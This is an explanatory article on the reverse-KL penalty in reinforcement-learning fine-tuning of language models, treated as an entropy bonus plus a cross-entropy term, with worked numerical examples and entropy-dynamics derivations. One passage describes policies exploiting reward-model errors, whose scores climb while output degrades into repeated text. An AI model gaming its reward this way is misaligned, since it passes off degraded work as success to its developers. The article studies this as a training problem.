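# The reverse-KL penalty split into an entropy bonus and a cross-entropy term toward the reference model

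## Entropy, cross-entropy and the penalty used in training language models

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. After training it on large collections of writing, developers commonly train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, each response receives a numerical score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more probable. Many recipes also subtract a penalty that grows as the model departs from a fixed earlier version of itself. This penalty is usually the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It has two parts. One favours spreading probability over many responses, and reinforcement learning researchers have long added this same quantity to their objectives as an "entropy bonus". The other favours responses to which the earlier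 version gives high probability. Published accounts differ on whether the combination makes a model's output more or less varied.

### The model as a policy

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one, appends it to the text, and repeats. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a version of GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

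In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability, and a language model already is one. It can serve as a policy at two scales. For a single step, the action is the next token. For a whole response y to a prompt x, the action is the entire response, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

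Here π is the policy, the model being trained. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities.

The reward, r(x, y), is usually one number for the whole response. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four continuations, then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. In mathematics and programming, a program can score the response instead, typically a verifier that checks the answer or runs tests (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Probe with Participation Trophies*).

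The penalty compares the policy with a fixed reference model, π_ref. This is usually a frozen copy of the policy from the start of reinforcement learning, and trainers use it only to compute probabilities for text the policy has produced. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used a model already fine-tuned on summaries of Reddit posts. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the instruction-tuned model as the most common choice and an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint as an alternative.

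### Entropy, cross-entropy and two divergences

The quantities in the penalty are all calculated from the negative logarithm of a probability, which measures how surprising an event is. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An event that is certain has a surprise of 0 nats, a fair coin landing heads has about 0.693, and an event with a one-in-a-hundred chance has about 4.6.

Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution at its own samples:

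H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

Entropy is high when probability is spread out and low when most of it is on a few outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.325, and a two-headed coin has zero.

Suppose now that the next token can only be "yes" or "no". The policy gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference gives them 0.7 and 0.3. Cross-entropy is the average surprise when the samples come from the policy but the probabilities come from the reference:

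H(π, π_ref) = −Σ π(a) log π_ref(a)

In the example, the cross-entropy to the reference is 0.441 nats. It would fall to 0.357 if the policy always answered "yes" and rise to 1.204 if it always answered "no". Cross-entropy to the reference is therefore lowest for a policy that always picks the reference's most probable token, even if that leaves little variety.

The reverse KL divergence averages the log-ratio, log π − log π_ref, over the policy's samples:

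KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a) log [π(a) / π_ref(a)]

Here it comes to 0.116 nats, which is the cross-entropy of 0.441 minus the policy's entropy of 0.325. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The forward KL divergence takes its average over the reference's samples instead:

KL(π_ref‖π) = Σ π_ref(a) log [π_ref(a) / π(a)]

The forward KL for the same two distributions is 0.154 nats. The difference from the reverse KL looks small, but it becomes infinite if the policy stops answering "no". The reverse KL is then 0.357 nats, while the forward KL is infinite because the reference still produces a token to which the policy gives zero probability. This is why textbooks describe forward KL as covering the whole target distribution and reverse KL as allowing a policy to settle on one part of it. Papers differ in how they use the two names, so the order of the arguments is a safer guide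 than the label.

All four formulas also apply to whole responses, with y in place of a. The entropy of a response is the expected sum of its next-token entropies, so longer responses tend to have higher entropy. Training logs usually report an average instead. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines policy entropy as the next-token entropy averaged over the positions in a response, then over responses and prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this average could in principle reach 10.8 nats, but in trained language models it is far lower, often a few tenths of a nat.

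### The penalised objective

With these pieces in place, the standard objective is short. Trainers look for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where the expectation runs over prompts from the training set and responses from the policy, and β sets the price of distance. Nobody can sum over every possible response, so trainers estimate the divergence from samples. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted β times the log-ratio from the reward of each response, which gives the same objective on average. Some of their runs aimed at a KL of 8 nats for continuations 24 tokens long. At that distance the policy typically gives its own text about 3,000 times the probability that the reference gives it (e⁸ ≈ 2,981), so a policy can incur a penalty of ordinary size and still have changed a great deal.

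Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy always produces the highest-scoring response, and if several responses tie for the top score, it can produce just one of them. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) calls this "distribution collapse" and treats the penalty as a remedy that makes preserving the original distribution part of the reward. The penalty also helps guard against errors in the reward model, which can be badly wrong on text unlike its training data. Lambert describes runs in which the score keeps climbing while real quality declines, with symptoms such as repeated text, sudden changes of language and strings of special characters. For Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty was also part of the task, because their labellers judged style and closeness to the original model had to supply coherence and relevance.

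Some systems are trained without the penalty. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, lists GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 among them, and notes that checkable rewards are much less prone to this kind of exploitation than reward models.

A different route to the same objective is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The data are pairs of responses to one prompt, with a label for the preferred response, y_w, and the rejected one, y_l. The method rests on a mathematical link between a reward function and the policy that maximises the penalised objective for it: up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of a response equals β times its log-ratio under that best policy. Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into a standard model of preferences,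 in which the chance of preferring one response depends on the difference in reward, and obtained the loss

−log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. At the start, when policy and reference coincide, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.693. Training lowers it by raising the log-ratio of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training, so neither the entropy nor the cross-entropy appears in the loss as a term that one could reweight directly.

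### Entropy bonuses and entropy collapse

Reinforcement learning had a use for entropy well before language models. An agent that learns from its own attempts can only discover what it tries, and *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the common policy-gradient methods tend to reduce a policy's uncertainty, sometimes before it has found a good solution. The traditional remedy is an entropy bonus, which changes the objective to

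E[r] + α · H(π)

with α as the entropy weight. Take two actions, one worth a reward of 1 and the other worth 0. Without a bonus the best policy always takes the rewarded action; with α = 0.5 it takes that action about 88% of the time and keeps sampling the alternative. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that such a term improved exploration by discouraging early convergence on poor deterministic policies, and credited the idea to Williams and Peng in 1991. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) included it as an option in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the source of the PPO method that later trained many language models. PPO also has a KL penalty of its own, but that one measures distance from the policy just before the current update and involves no fixed reference.

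An entropy bonus does not favor any action over another. The survey points out that it is a special case of a relative-entropy penalty in which the reference policy has maximum entropy. For a language model, that reference would choose tokens uniformly at random and produce gibberish, so the choice of reference matters a lot.

Low entropy is a practical concern in language-model training because many current methods sample several responses to a prompt and credit each with its reward minus the group's average. If all the samples are the same, every difference is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which training reinforces the higher-reward responses and concentrates the distribution, which reduces exploration and concentrates the distribution further. In the run it reports, a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070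 nats over 250 steps.

Such a fast fall towards zero is called entropy collapse. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models from four families on mathematics and code, with the penalty coefficient set to zero. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. The curve R = −a·exp(H) + b fitted the relation between validation score R and entropy H, which suggests that the score reaches a ceiling of b − a when entropy falls to zero. The relation is strong, but it was measured in runs without intervention, so it does not show that keeping entropy up would raise the score. Cui and colleagues also note that other models and training data have given different patterns.

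A model whose entropy has collapsed gives users much the same answer each time. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also links more severe collapse to worse calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matches its accuracy less closely. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends actively controlling entropy throughout training. However, *What Broke & Why* observes that output becomes incoherent when entropy is very high.

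### Does the penalty raise entropy?

The reverse KL contains the policy's entropy with a minus sign, so subtracting the KL from the reward adds an entropy bonus. *From r to Q* (2024) writes the objective as reward plus β log π_ref plus β times the entropy. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty "acts as an entropy bonus" and deters the policy from collapsing to a single mode, and Rafailov and colleagues credited it with maintaining diversity. Yet *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that under common settings, such as a weak penalty, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is itself concentrated on one high-reward region. Whether the penalty raises the policy's entropy depends on what one compares the policy with.

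Even an explicit entropy bonus does not guarantee that the policy's entropy rises from one update to the next. *Magistral* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model, describes entropy falling on mathematics data despite a bonus, but rising out of control on a mixture of mathematics and code with the same coefficient. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, also found the bonus highly sensitive to its coefficient. The reward itself affects entropy at every update, and the bonus may be too weak to offset that effect.

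Entropy can also be compared with its level in the same training run without the penalty. The penalty can raise entropy in this sense even if entropy falls throughout training, as long as it would otherwise have fallen faster. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), which studies a model that writes database queries, entropy dropped from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps without the penalty. With a small coefficient that began at 0.005 and reached zero at step 80, entropy fell more slowly and accuracy kept improving for longer. This result comes from one model and one coefficient schedule.

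In the yes-or-no example, the reference has an entropy of 0.611 nats. A policy with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has lower entropy, which rises if the penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference. A policy with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 has an entropy of 0.693 nats, which the same penalty lowers. Without a reward, both policies would end at 0.611 nats. A reward for "yes" leaves the policy's entropy below that level, while a mild reward for "no", the reference's less likely answer, leaves it above.

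## The identity worked through, and who has read it this way

### One token

A single line of algebra explains why the same penalty can push entropy in either direction. Fix the prompt and the text so far, and let a stand for a possible next token. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the sum that defines the reverse KL separates into two:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a) log π(a) − Σ π(a) log π_ref(a) = −H(π) + H(π, π_ref)

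The identity is exact as long as the reference gives nonzero probability to every token the policy can produce. Otherwise, both the cross-entropy and the KL are infinite. Subtracting β times the KL in the training objective is the same as adding βH(π) and subtracting βH(π, π_ref).

Textbooks such as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) apply the same identity to pre-training, in which a model learns to predict a fixed body of text. The average there is over the text, whose entropy the model cannot change, so lowering the cross-entropy lowers the KL by the same amount. In reinforcement learning, the average is over the policy's own samples, whose entropy training also changes, so dropping the entropy term would change the objective.

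Suppose a model has to continue the words "She opened", and only three tokens are possible. The reference model gives "the" a probability of 0.7, "a" 0.2 and "her" 0.1. The table compares five policies with the reference model, with values in nats.

| Policy | "the" | "a" | "her" | Entropy | Cross-entropy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.802 | 0.802 | 0 |
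| Sharper | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.375 | 0.496 | 0.121 |
| Flatter | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.081 | 1.282 | 0.201 |
| Uniform | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.099 | 1.423 | 0.324 |
| Always "the" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.357 | 0.357 |

An entropy bonus alone would favour the flatter policy by about 0.71 nats, but the KL penalty favours the sharper one. The flatter policy puts more probability on "a" and "her", which raises its cross-entropy by about 0.79 nats, more than its advantage in entropy.

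Cross-entropy is an average of fixed values (0.357 nats for "the", 1.609 for "a" and 2.303 for "her"), weighted by the policy's probabilities. It is therefore linear in those probabilities. Moving one percentage point from "a" to "the" lowers it by 0.0125 nats, whether the policy is nearly uniform or nearly certain. Because it is linear, cross-entropy is lowest when a single token has all the probability, in this example "the". A penalty made of cross-entropy alone would push even an exact copy of the reference toward always choosing "the".

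The entropy term prevents this because it is curved. Moving a little probability from "a" to "the" reduces entropy by log π("the") − log π("a") per unit moved. At the reference's own probabilities, that rate is 1.253 nats, exactly the rate at which the cross-entropy falls, so the two effects cancel and the KL is at its minimum of zero. At the sharper policy, entropy falls by 2.420 nats per unit while the cross-entropy still falls by 1.253, so any further move in the same direction raises the penalty. The rate of entropy loss grows without limit as the probability of "a" approaches zero.

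Lambert describes the reverse KL as large when the policy puts substantial probability where the reference puts little. Nearly all of the penalty in that case comes from the cross-entropy. If the policy assigns a probability of 0.5 to a token and the reference assigns it one in a million, the token adds 6.9 nats to the cross-entropy and only 0.35 to the entropy.

### Whole responses and rewards per token

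Log-probabilities add up over the tokens of a response, and so do log-ratios. Averaging over responses from the policy gives the chain rule:

KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) = E[ Σₜ KL(π(·|x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π_ref(·|x, y₍<t₎)) ]

Here y₍<t₎ is the part of the response before position t. Entropy and cross-entropy follow the same rule, so the identity holds for whole responses as it does for tokens. *Probe with Participation Trophies*, which calls this direction of the divergence "forward", states that the rule for entropy holds only if the token-level and response-level entropies use the same procedure for generating text and for stopping. The equality fails if a trainer samples at one temperature and computes token entropies at another.

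Each term in the sum is weighted by how often the policy reaches that position. Suppose the sharper policy matches the reference everywhere after "the" and "a", but differs from it by 2 nats at the token after "her". Although the reference would reach that position 10% of the time, the policy reaches it only 2% of the time, so the difference adds 0.04 nats to the KL of the response.

Over whole responses, the cross-entropy term favours the response with the highest probability under the reference, and picking the top token at each step can miss it. Suppose the reference gives "the" a probability of 0.7 and "a" a probability of 0.2. If "the" leads to ten equally likely endings, each of those responses has a probability of 0.07. If "a" leads to one certain ending, that response has a probability of 0.2. Cross-entropy and entropy are both sums of non-negative terms over positions, so penalising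 cross-entropy alone tends to favour short responses, while rewarding entropy tends to favour long ones. In the KL, the two offset each other at each position, leaving a penalty only where the policy differs from the reference.

That penalty still accumulates. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026), which studies how models learn to check their own work, divides a response into long passages of text and brief decisions, such as whether to stop. The penalty for changing how the model writes a passage is proportional to the passage's length, but the penalty for changing a decision does not grow with length, so the same β restrains the model's writing far more than its decisions.

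Training software usually needs a number for each token, and the identity supplies one:

β log π_ref(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) − β log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version in which the reward model's score arrives at the end of the response, while every token has its own share of the penalty. A sampled token's share can be positive or negative. With the sharper policy and β = 1, it is −0.251 for "the", +0.916 for "a" and +1.609 for "her". "Her" is the reference's least likely token, which contributes −2.303, but the policy makes it rarer still, so −log π contributes +3.912. Weighted by how often the policy draws each token, the three values average −0.121, which is the negative of the KL. Unlike an ordinary reward, which stays the same for a given token throughout training, this share changes with every update because it depends on the policy's current probabilities.

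### A uniform reference

If the reference gives each of V tokens the same probability, 1/V, then −log π_ref equals log V for every token. The cross-entropy is log V whatever the policy does, and the identity becomes

KL(π‖uniform) = log V − H(π)

When the reference is uniform, the KL equals log V minus the policy's entropy, so penalising it is the same as giving an entropy bonus, apart from the constant log V. With three tokens, log V is 1.099. The sharper policy has a KL of 0.723 and the flatter one 0.018, whereas under the original reference the flatter policy had the larger KL.

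The constant makes no difference for a single decision, since every policy incurs it. It can matter over a sequence of decisions whose length depends on the policy, as Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) found on Atari games in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*. They started from DQN, which estimates each action's expected future score and uses the highest estimate as the value of the next state. A one-line code change replaced that maximum with a smoothed version suited to an objective that includes entropy. They ran the modified method once with an entropy bonus and once with a KL penalty toward the uniform policy. Both runs used the same rule for random exploration, and their training targets differed only by a constant that depends on the number of actions.

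The constant applies at every step, so its total depends on how long the game lasts. An entropy bonus never lowers the return at a step, while a KL penalty never raises it. With six actions and an entropy weight of 0.1, they differ by about 0.18 per step. In games that continue until the player loses, the bonus makes survival worth more. The version with the bonus seemed to do slightly better than standard DQN, and the version with the KL penalty did worse, so Schulman and colleagues suggested that the benefit might come from the constant rather than the entropy. Their two runs per game are weak evidence for the ranking, but the effect on incentives follows from the arithmetic alone.

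A language model also determines when a response stops, because the end of a response is a token. Replacing a KL penalty with an entropy bonus removes the reference model and, if the code sums over tokens, also turns a penalty that grows with response length into a bonus that grows with it.

### From dialogue to a standard form

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) gave an early reading of the penalty as two terms with separate functions in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They trained a chatbot on a fixed collection of conversations between people and chatbots, using signals such as the sentiment of people's replies as the reward. The model could not hold new conversations while it learned. With a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens, most possible replies never occur in such a collection, so the value estimates for them are noisy.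 A method that takes the maximum over noisy estimates tends to select overestimates, and without new conversations nothing corrects them.

Their remedy was a penalty on the KL from a pre-trained language model. They started from the objective for a whole sequence, E[r]/c − KL, in which dividing the reward by c has the same effect as multiplying the penalty by β. They rewrote this as a sum over tokens of r/c + log π_ref − log π, and replaced the average of −log π with the policy's entropy. They explained that the log π_ref term favours realistic choices likely to be in the data. They called the −log π term analogous to entropy regularisation and wanted it because dialogue models often collapse to a few dull, repeated replies. Their objective gives both terms the same weight. The algebra doesn't require equal weights, and Distral, a 2017 method for learning several tasks together, had already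 used two weights.

Like Ziegler and colleagues a year earlier, Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation models with a penalty that subtracted the same log-ratio. They wanted it to act as an entropy bonus and to stop the policy from producing summaries too unlike those in the reward model's training data. These two purposes resemble the two terms, but the match is loose, because the protection against collapse also depends on the reference. A policy that always produces the same response y has a KL of −log π_ref(y). For "the" in the example this is 0.357 nats, and if the reference gave "the" a probability of 0.99 it would be 0.01. The penalty therefore discourages collapse only to the extent that the reference is itself spread out. Over a whole response the KL can be much larger. For a 40-token summary with an average surprise of 1 nat per token, it would be 40 nats before multiplication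 by β.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, which looks at how varied the outputs of two OpenAI models are, gives a related reading. It argues that the penalty holds the policy's entropy close to the base model's, and that ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such constraint. "Close" is an overstatement, because the sharper policy in the table has lost more than half of its entropy while being only 0.121 nats from the reference.

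*From r to Q* puts β log π_ref in the reward and keeps entropy as a separate term, which turns penalised training into maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a framework with established theory. The paper uses this to show that a language model's logits, the raw scores behind its probabilities, are always the optimal value estimates for some reward function. It places the label "KL penalty" under β log π_ref alone, which is only the cross-entropy part. This could mislead a reader into putting the full KL there while keeping the separate entropy term, which would count the entropy twice.

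Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, prove the same rewriting as a proposition and use it to build a scoring method. In the maximum-entropy framework, a policy's log-probabilities carry information about the reward it implicitly maximises. They therefore score a response by a weighted sum of two log-probabilities, one with the user's stated preferences in the prompt and one without. If a user wants enjoyable ways to study mathematics but dislikes games, the model can generate several answers and the method can keep the one with the highest score, with no further training.

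### Whether entropy is worth having

These accounts treat the entropy term as an advantage. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* offers a reason for wanting it that has little to do with exploration. In this reading the reference is a prior, the reward is evidence, and training should produce the posterior that combines them:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose "a" earns a reward of 1, the other two tokens earn nothing, and β = 1. The prior of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 becomes a posterior of 0.521, 0.405 and 0.074. "The" and "her" keep their ratio of seven to one, since the reward does not distinguish between them.

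Substituting this formula into the penalised objective gives

E[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The policy does not affect Z, so maximising the left side means bringing the policy as close as possible to the posterior in KL. The identity also splits this new KL into an entropy term and a cross-entropy to the posterior. The entropy term is why the policy has to match a distribution. Without it, only the cross-entropy would remain, and the policy would again move to a corner, always giving the posterior's most probable response.

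The paper argues that a language model should produce a distribution of responses rather than only the best one, even when the reward is perfect and one response is the best. A footnote concedes that there is a case for caring only about the single best output in translation or summarisation, but gives reasons to keep the full distribution. It lets users measure the model's uncertainty. The single most probable output is also often poor, and methods that compare many samples, such as taking the most common answer from several chains of reasoning, can improve on it.

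There is a serious case for the opposite view, that training should often end with a zero-entropy policy. A model should produce the output it estimates to be best, and randomness does not improve that choice. If a user wants ten different answers, the reward can score each one as if the previous ones had failed, so that near-copies score poorly. Keeping the policy close to a model of web text is an indirect way to get the same variety. Even on this view, entropy is useful during training because it keeps the policy exploring, and a KL penalty can keep the policy from changing faster than the reward model can follow. Stiennon and colleagues valued the penalty as an entropy bonus in training, but for their final human evaluations they took the most probable token at every step because this gave better results than random sampling.

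Much of the disagreement is about how far to trust the reward. If it captures everything people want from a response, there is little reason to stay near the reference for its own sake. If the reward model has errors, the reference supplies information that the reward lacks, and a policy that only maximizes the reward discards that information. The intended use also matters, because predicting what people would write requires accurate probabilities, while choosing actions may require only finding the best one.

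The Bayesian paper also argues on empirical grounds that KL-penalized reinforcement learning works because it fits a target distribution, since reinforcement learning without the penalty leads to degenerate text, while methods that fit a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. The claim about degenerate text has weakened since 2022. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes a run that trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with β = 0, in which the reward from a verifier climbed over about a million episodes. The run is evidence against the claim that such training must degenerate, but it doesn't resolve the concern about diversity, because a rising reward doesn't show whether the answers became less varied.

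Matching a posterior does not guarantee variety either. In the example with a reward for "a", lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises that token's posterior probability from 0.405 to 0.9998. A policy that matched this target perfectly would have almost no entropy. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* therefore examines the target for the cause of collapse. The target depends jointly on the reward, the reference, and the type and strength of the penalty.

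## Theory of a single step: when the penalty raises or lowers entropy

The posterior describes the policy that penalised training would reach at its optimum, whereas training logs track individual updates. A penalty that eventually raises entropy can lower it along the way. For a small update, a covariance formula gives the sign of the entropy change.

### The covariance formula

A language model computes a logit z(a) for each token and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, π(a) = exp z(a) / Σ exp z(b). Suppose an update changes the probabilities by small amounts Δπ(a). These changes sum to zero, because probabilities always sum to one. The derivative of −π log π is −log π − 1, and the constant drops out of the sum, so to first order the entropy changes by

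ΔH ≈ −Σ Δπ(a) log π(a)

A small change in a probability equals the probability times the change in its logarithm. Putting π(a) Δlog π(a) in place of Δπ(a) turns the sum into an average over the policy's samples. The average of Δlog π is zero to first order, which makes the result a covariance:

ΔH ≈ −Cov_π(log π, Δlog π)

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, where each average weights tokens by their probability under the policy. An update lowers entropy when it mostly raises the probabilities of tokens that are already likely, and increases entropy when it mostly raises those of unlikely tokens.

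The sharper policy from the "She opened" example gives "the", "a" and "her" probabilities of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02. If an update moves one percentage point from "a" to "the", the formula predicts that entropy falls by 0.0242 nats, and recomputing the entropy gives 0.0249. The error comes from the curvature of the entropy and shrinks faster than the step does.

Cui and colleagues state the result using changes in logits instead of log-probabilities, and credit the derivation to Liu (2025). The two versions agree because the changes differ only by a constant, which does not affect the covariance. Their lemma assumes a small step and a tabular policy, in which each token in each context has its own logit that can change independently. It also treats how often the policy reaches each context as fixed, although an update changes that too. The tabular assumption is false for a real network, because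 all the logits depend on the same parameters. The covariance formula does not need this assumption, since it uses only the logit changes, however they were produced. The assumption matters when a theorem predicts those changes from the reward.

Raising the logit of a single token a by a small amount ε changes the entropy by −ε π(a) [log π(a) + H(π)]. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) gives the same derivative, assuming that the other logits barely move. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this expression to derive a threshold of e^(−H). Rewarding a token raises entropy if its probability is below the threshold and lowers it if its probability is above. For the sharper policy the threshold is 0.687, and only "the" exceeds it. For the flatter policy, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the threshold is 0.339, so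 the token "a" is just above it even though it is not the most likely token.

A gradient step that reinforces one sampled token also lowers the other logits, each in proportion to its token's probability. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes this effect, which adds the term Σ π(a)² [log π(a) + H(π)]. The sum is never negative, so the threshold moves up slightly. Reinforcing "a" under the flatter policy then raises entropy by a tiny amount instead of lowering it. Such reversals occur only for tokens near the threshold, where the effect on entropy is small.

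### A natural-gradient step on the penalty

To apply the formula, one has to know how an update on the penalty moves the logits. The simplest case is the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the parameters. For a reward, such a step changes each logit by ηA(a). Here η is the learning rate, and A(a) is the advantage, the amount by which a token's expected reward exceeds the policy's average. This gives Cui and colleagues' theorem for the natural gradient:

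ΔH ≈ −η Cov_π(log π, A)

They do not apply this theorem to the reference penalty, so the extension that follows is derived here. The penalty gives each token a score of −β [log π(a) − log π_ref(a)]. The score changes with the policy, but this adds only β Σ Δπ(a) to the change in the penalty, and that sum is zero. The score can therefore take the place of the advantage:

ΔH ≈ ηβ Cov_π(log π, log π − log π_ref)
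= ηβ [Var_π(log π) − Cov_π(log π, log π_ref)]

The variance of log π comes from the entropy bonus. It is never negative, and it is zero only when every token the policy uses has the same probability. The covariance of log π with log π_ref comes from the cross-entropy term, which lowers entropy when the covariance is positive. This is the case in most contexts, because the policy and the reference largely agree on which tokens are likely.

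With a uniform reference, the covariance is zero, so only the entropy bonus has an effect and the step raises entropy. When the reference equals the policy, the variance and the covariance are equal and cancel. If the policy ranks tokens in the opposite order to the reference, the covariance is negative, and the cross-entropy term raises entropy along with the bonus.

A policy that is a sharpened or flattened copy of the reference also gives a clear answer. Let π be proportional to π_ref raised to a power γ, which is what sampling from the reference at a temperature of 1/γ produces. Then log π equals γ log π_ref plus a constant, and the change becomes

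ΔH ≈ ηβ (1 − 1/γ) Var_π(log π)

The step raises the policy's entropy when γ is above one, where the policy is sharper than the reference, and lowers it when γ is between zero and one, where the policy is flatter.

The three-token example fits this pattern. Squaring the reference probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and rescaling them gives 0.907, 0.074 and 0.019, which are close to the sharper policy's probabilities. The sharper policy has a variance of 0.686 and a covariance with the reference of 0.353, so its entropy rises by 0.33 per unit of ηβ. The flatter policy has a variance of 0.034 and a covariance of 0.135, so its entropy falls by 0.10 per unit of ηβ.

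The bracket can also be read as a linear regression of log π_ref on log π, with each token weighted by its probability under the policy. The step raises entropy if the slope is below one and lowers it if the slope is above one. The slope is 0.52 for the sharper policy and 3.92 for the flatter one. In the flatter case, tokens with nearly equal probabilities under the policy have very different probabilities under the reference, so moving toward the reference spreads their probabilities apart.

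These figures are rates, but training takes finite steps, so they only approximate the change in entropy. For a tabular policy, a natural-gradient step on the penalty alone produces a new policy proportional to π^(1−ηβ) × π_ref^(ηβ), which lies on a path between the two distributions. With ηβ = 0.1, the rates give an entropy rise of 0.033 nats for the sharper policy, and the exact rise is 0.034. For the flatter policy, they give a fall of 0.010 nats, and the exact fall is 0.012.

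The approximation fails for a uniform policy, where the variance and the covariance are both zero. The predicted change in entropy is then zero, but any step away from uniform must lower entropy. In the example, the same step lowers it by 0.003 nats. The sign rule is therefore informative only when the bracket is large compared with the curvature that the first-order formula leaves out.

### Why comparing the two entropies does not settle the sign

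In both three-token cases, the step moves the policy's entropy toward that of the reference. But the penalty does not always raise entropy when the policy has less of it than the reference, as an example with a vocabulary of twelve tokens shows.

Let the policy give the first token a probability of 0.6, the second 0.3999, and each of the other ten 0.00001. Let the reference give the first token 0.3, the second 0.05, and each of the other ten 0.065. The policy's entropy is 0.67 nats and the reference's is 2.29. The penalty still lowers the policy's entropy, at a rate of 0.124, because the covariance (0.175) is larger than the variance (0.051).

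Most of the reference's entropy comes from the ten tokens that the policy almost never produces. On the other two tokens, the reference is sharper than the policy, with odds of six to one in favor of the first token compared with the policy's three to two. A step toward the reference makes the split between these two tokens more uneven, which lowers the policy's entropy by 0.135 nats per unit of ηβ. The step also greatly raises the log-probabilities of the ten rare tokens, but their combined probability under the policy is one in ten thousand, so this raises entropy by only 0.011 nats per unit of ηβ.

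Comparing the entropies does give the right answer eventually. If the penalty acts alone and the policy follows the path to the reference, its entropy falls from 0.67 to about 0.63 nats roughly a third of the way along, measured by the exponent on π_ref. It returns to its starting value a little after halfway and then climbs to 2.29 nats. With a reward in the objective, the policy may never get that far, so the entropy in a training log could fall without rising later.

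This case resembles a common situation in text. A reference model spreads small amounts of probability over many plausible continuations, while a trained policy may have suppressed all but two and split its probability about evenly between them. The penalty's immediate effect on entropy then depends much more on the reference's relative probabilities for those two than on how much probability it gives the others.

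### Plain gradients and real networks

Cui and colleagues point out that language-model trainers rarely use natural gradients, because they take too long to compute. Their theorem for the ordinary policy gradient starts from a different logit change, η π(a) A(a), in which the token's own probability appears as an extra factor. The factor arises because the policy rarely samples a rare token and so rarely receives a gradient from it. Their result is

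ΔH ≈ −η Cov_π(log π, π A)

Putting the penalty's centred score in place of A gives

ΔH ≈ ηβ Σ π(a)² [log π(a) + H(π)] [log π(a) − log π_ref(a) − KL(π‖π_ref)]

The natural-gradient formula is the same sum with π(a) in place of π(a)². Squaring the probabilities shrinks the contribution of rare tokens, so the two formulas can give opposite signs when rare tokens determine the sign of the natural-gradient result. The table shows this for a second twelve-token policy with the same reference as before. The policy gives the first token probability 0.6, the second 0.39, and each of the other ten 0.001. All values are per unit of η, with β = 1.

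| Policy | Variance of log π | Covariance with log π_ref | Natural gradient | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharper, three tokens | 0.686 | 0.353 | +0.333 | +0.045 |
| Flatter, three tokens | 0.034 | 0.135 | −0.101 | −0.032 |
| Twelve tokens, rare ones at 0.00001 | 0.051 | 0.175 | −0.124 | −0.065 |
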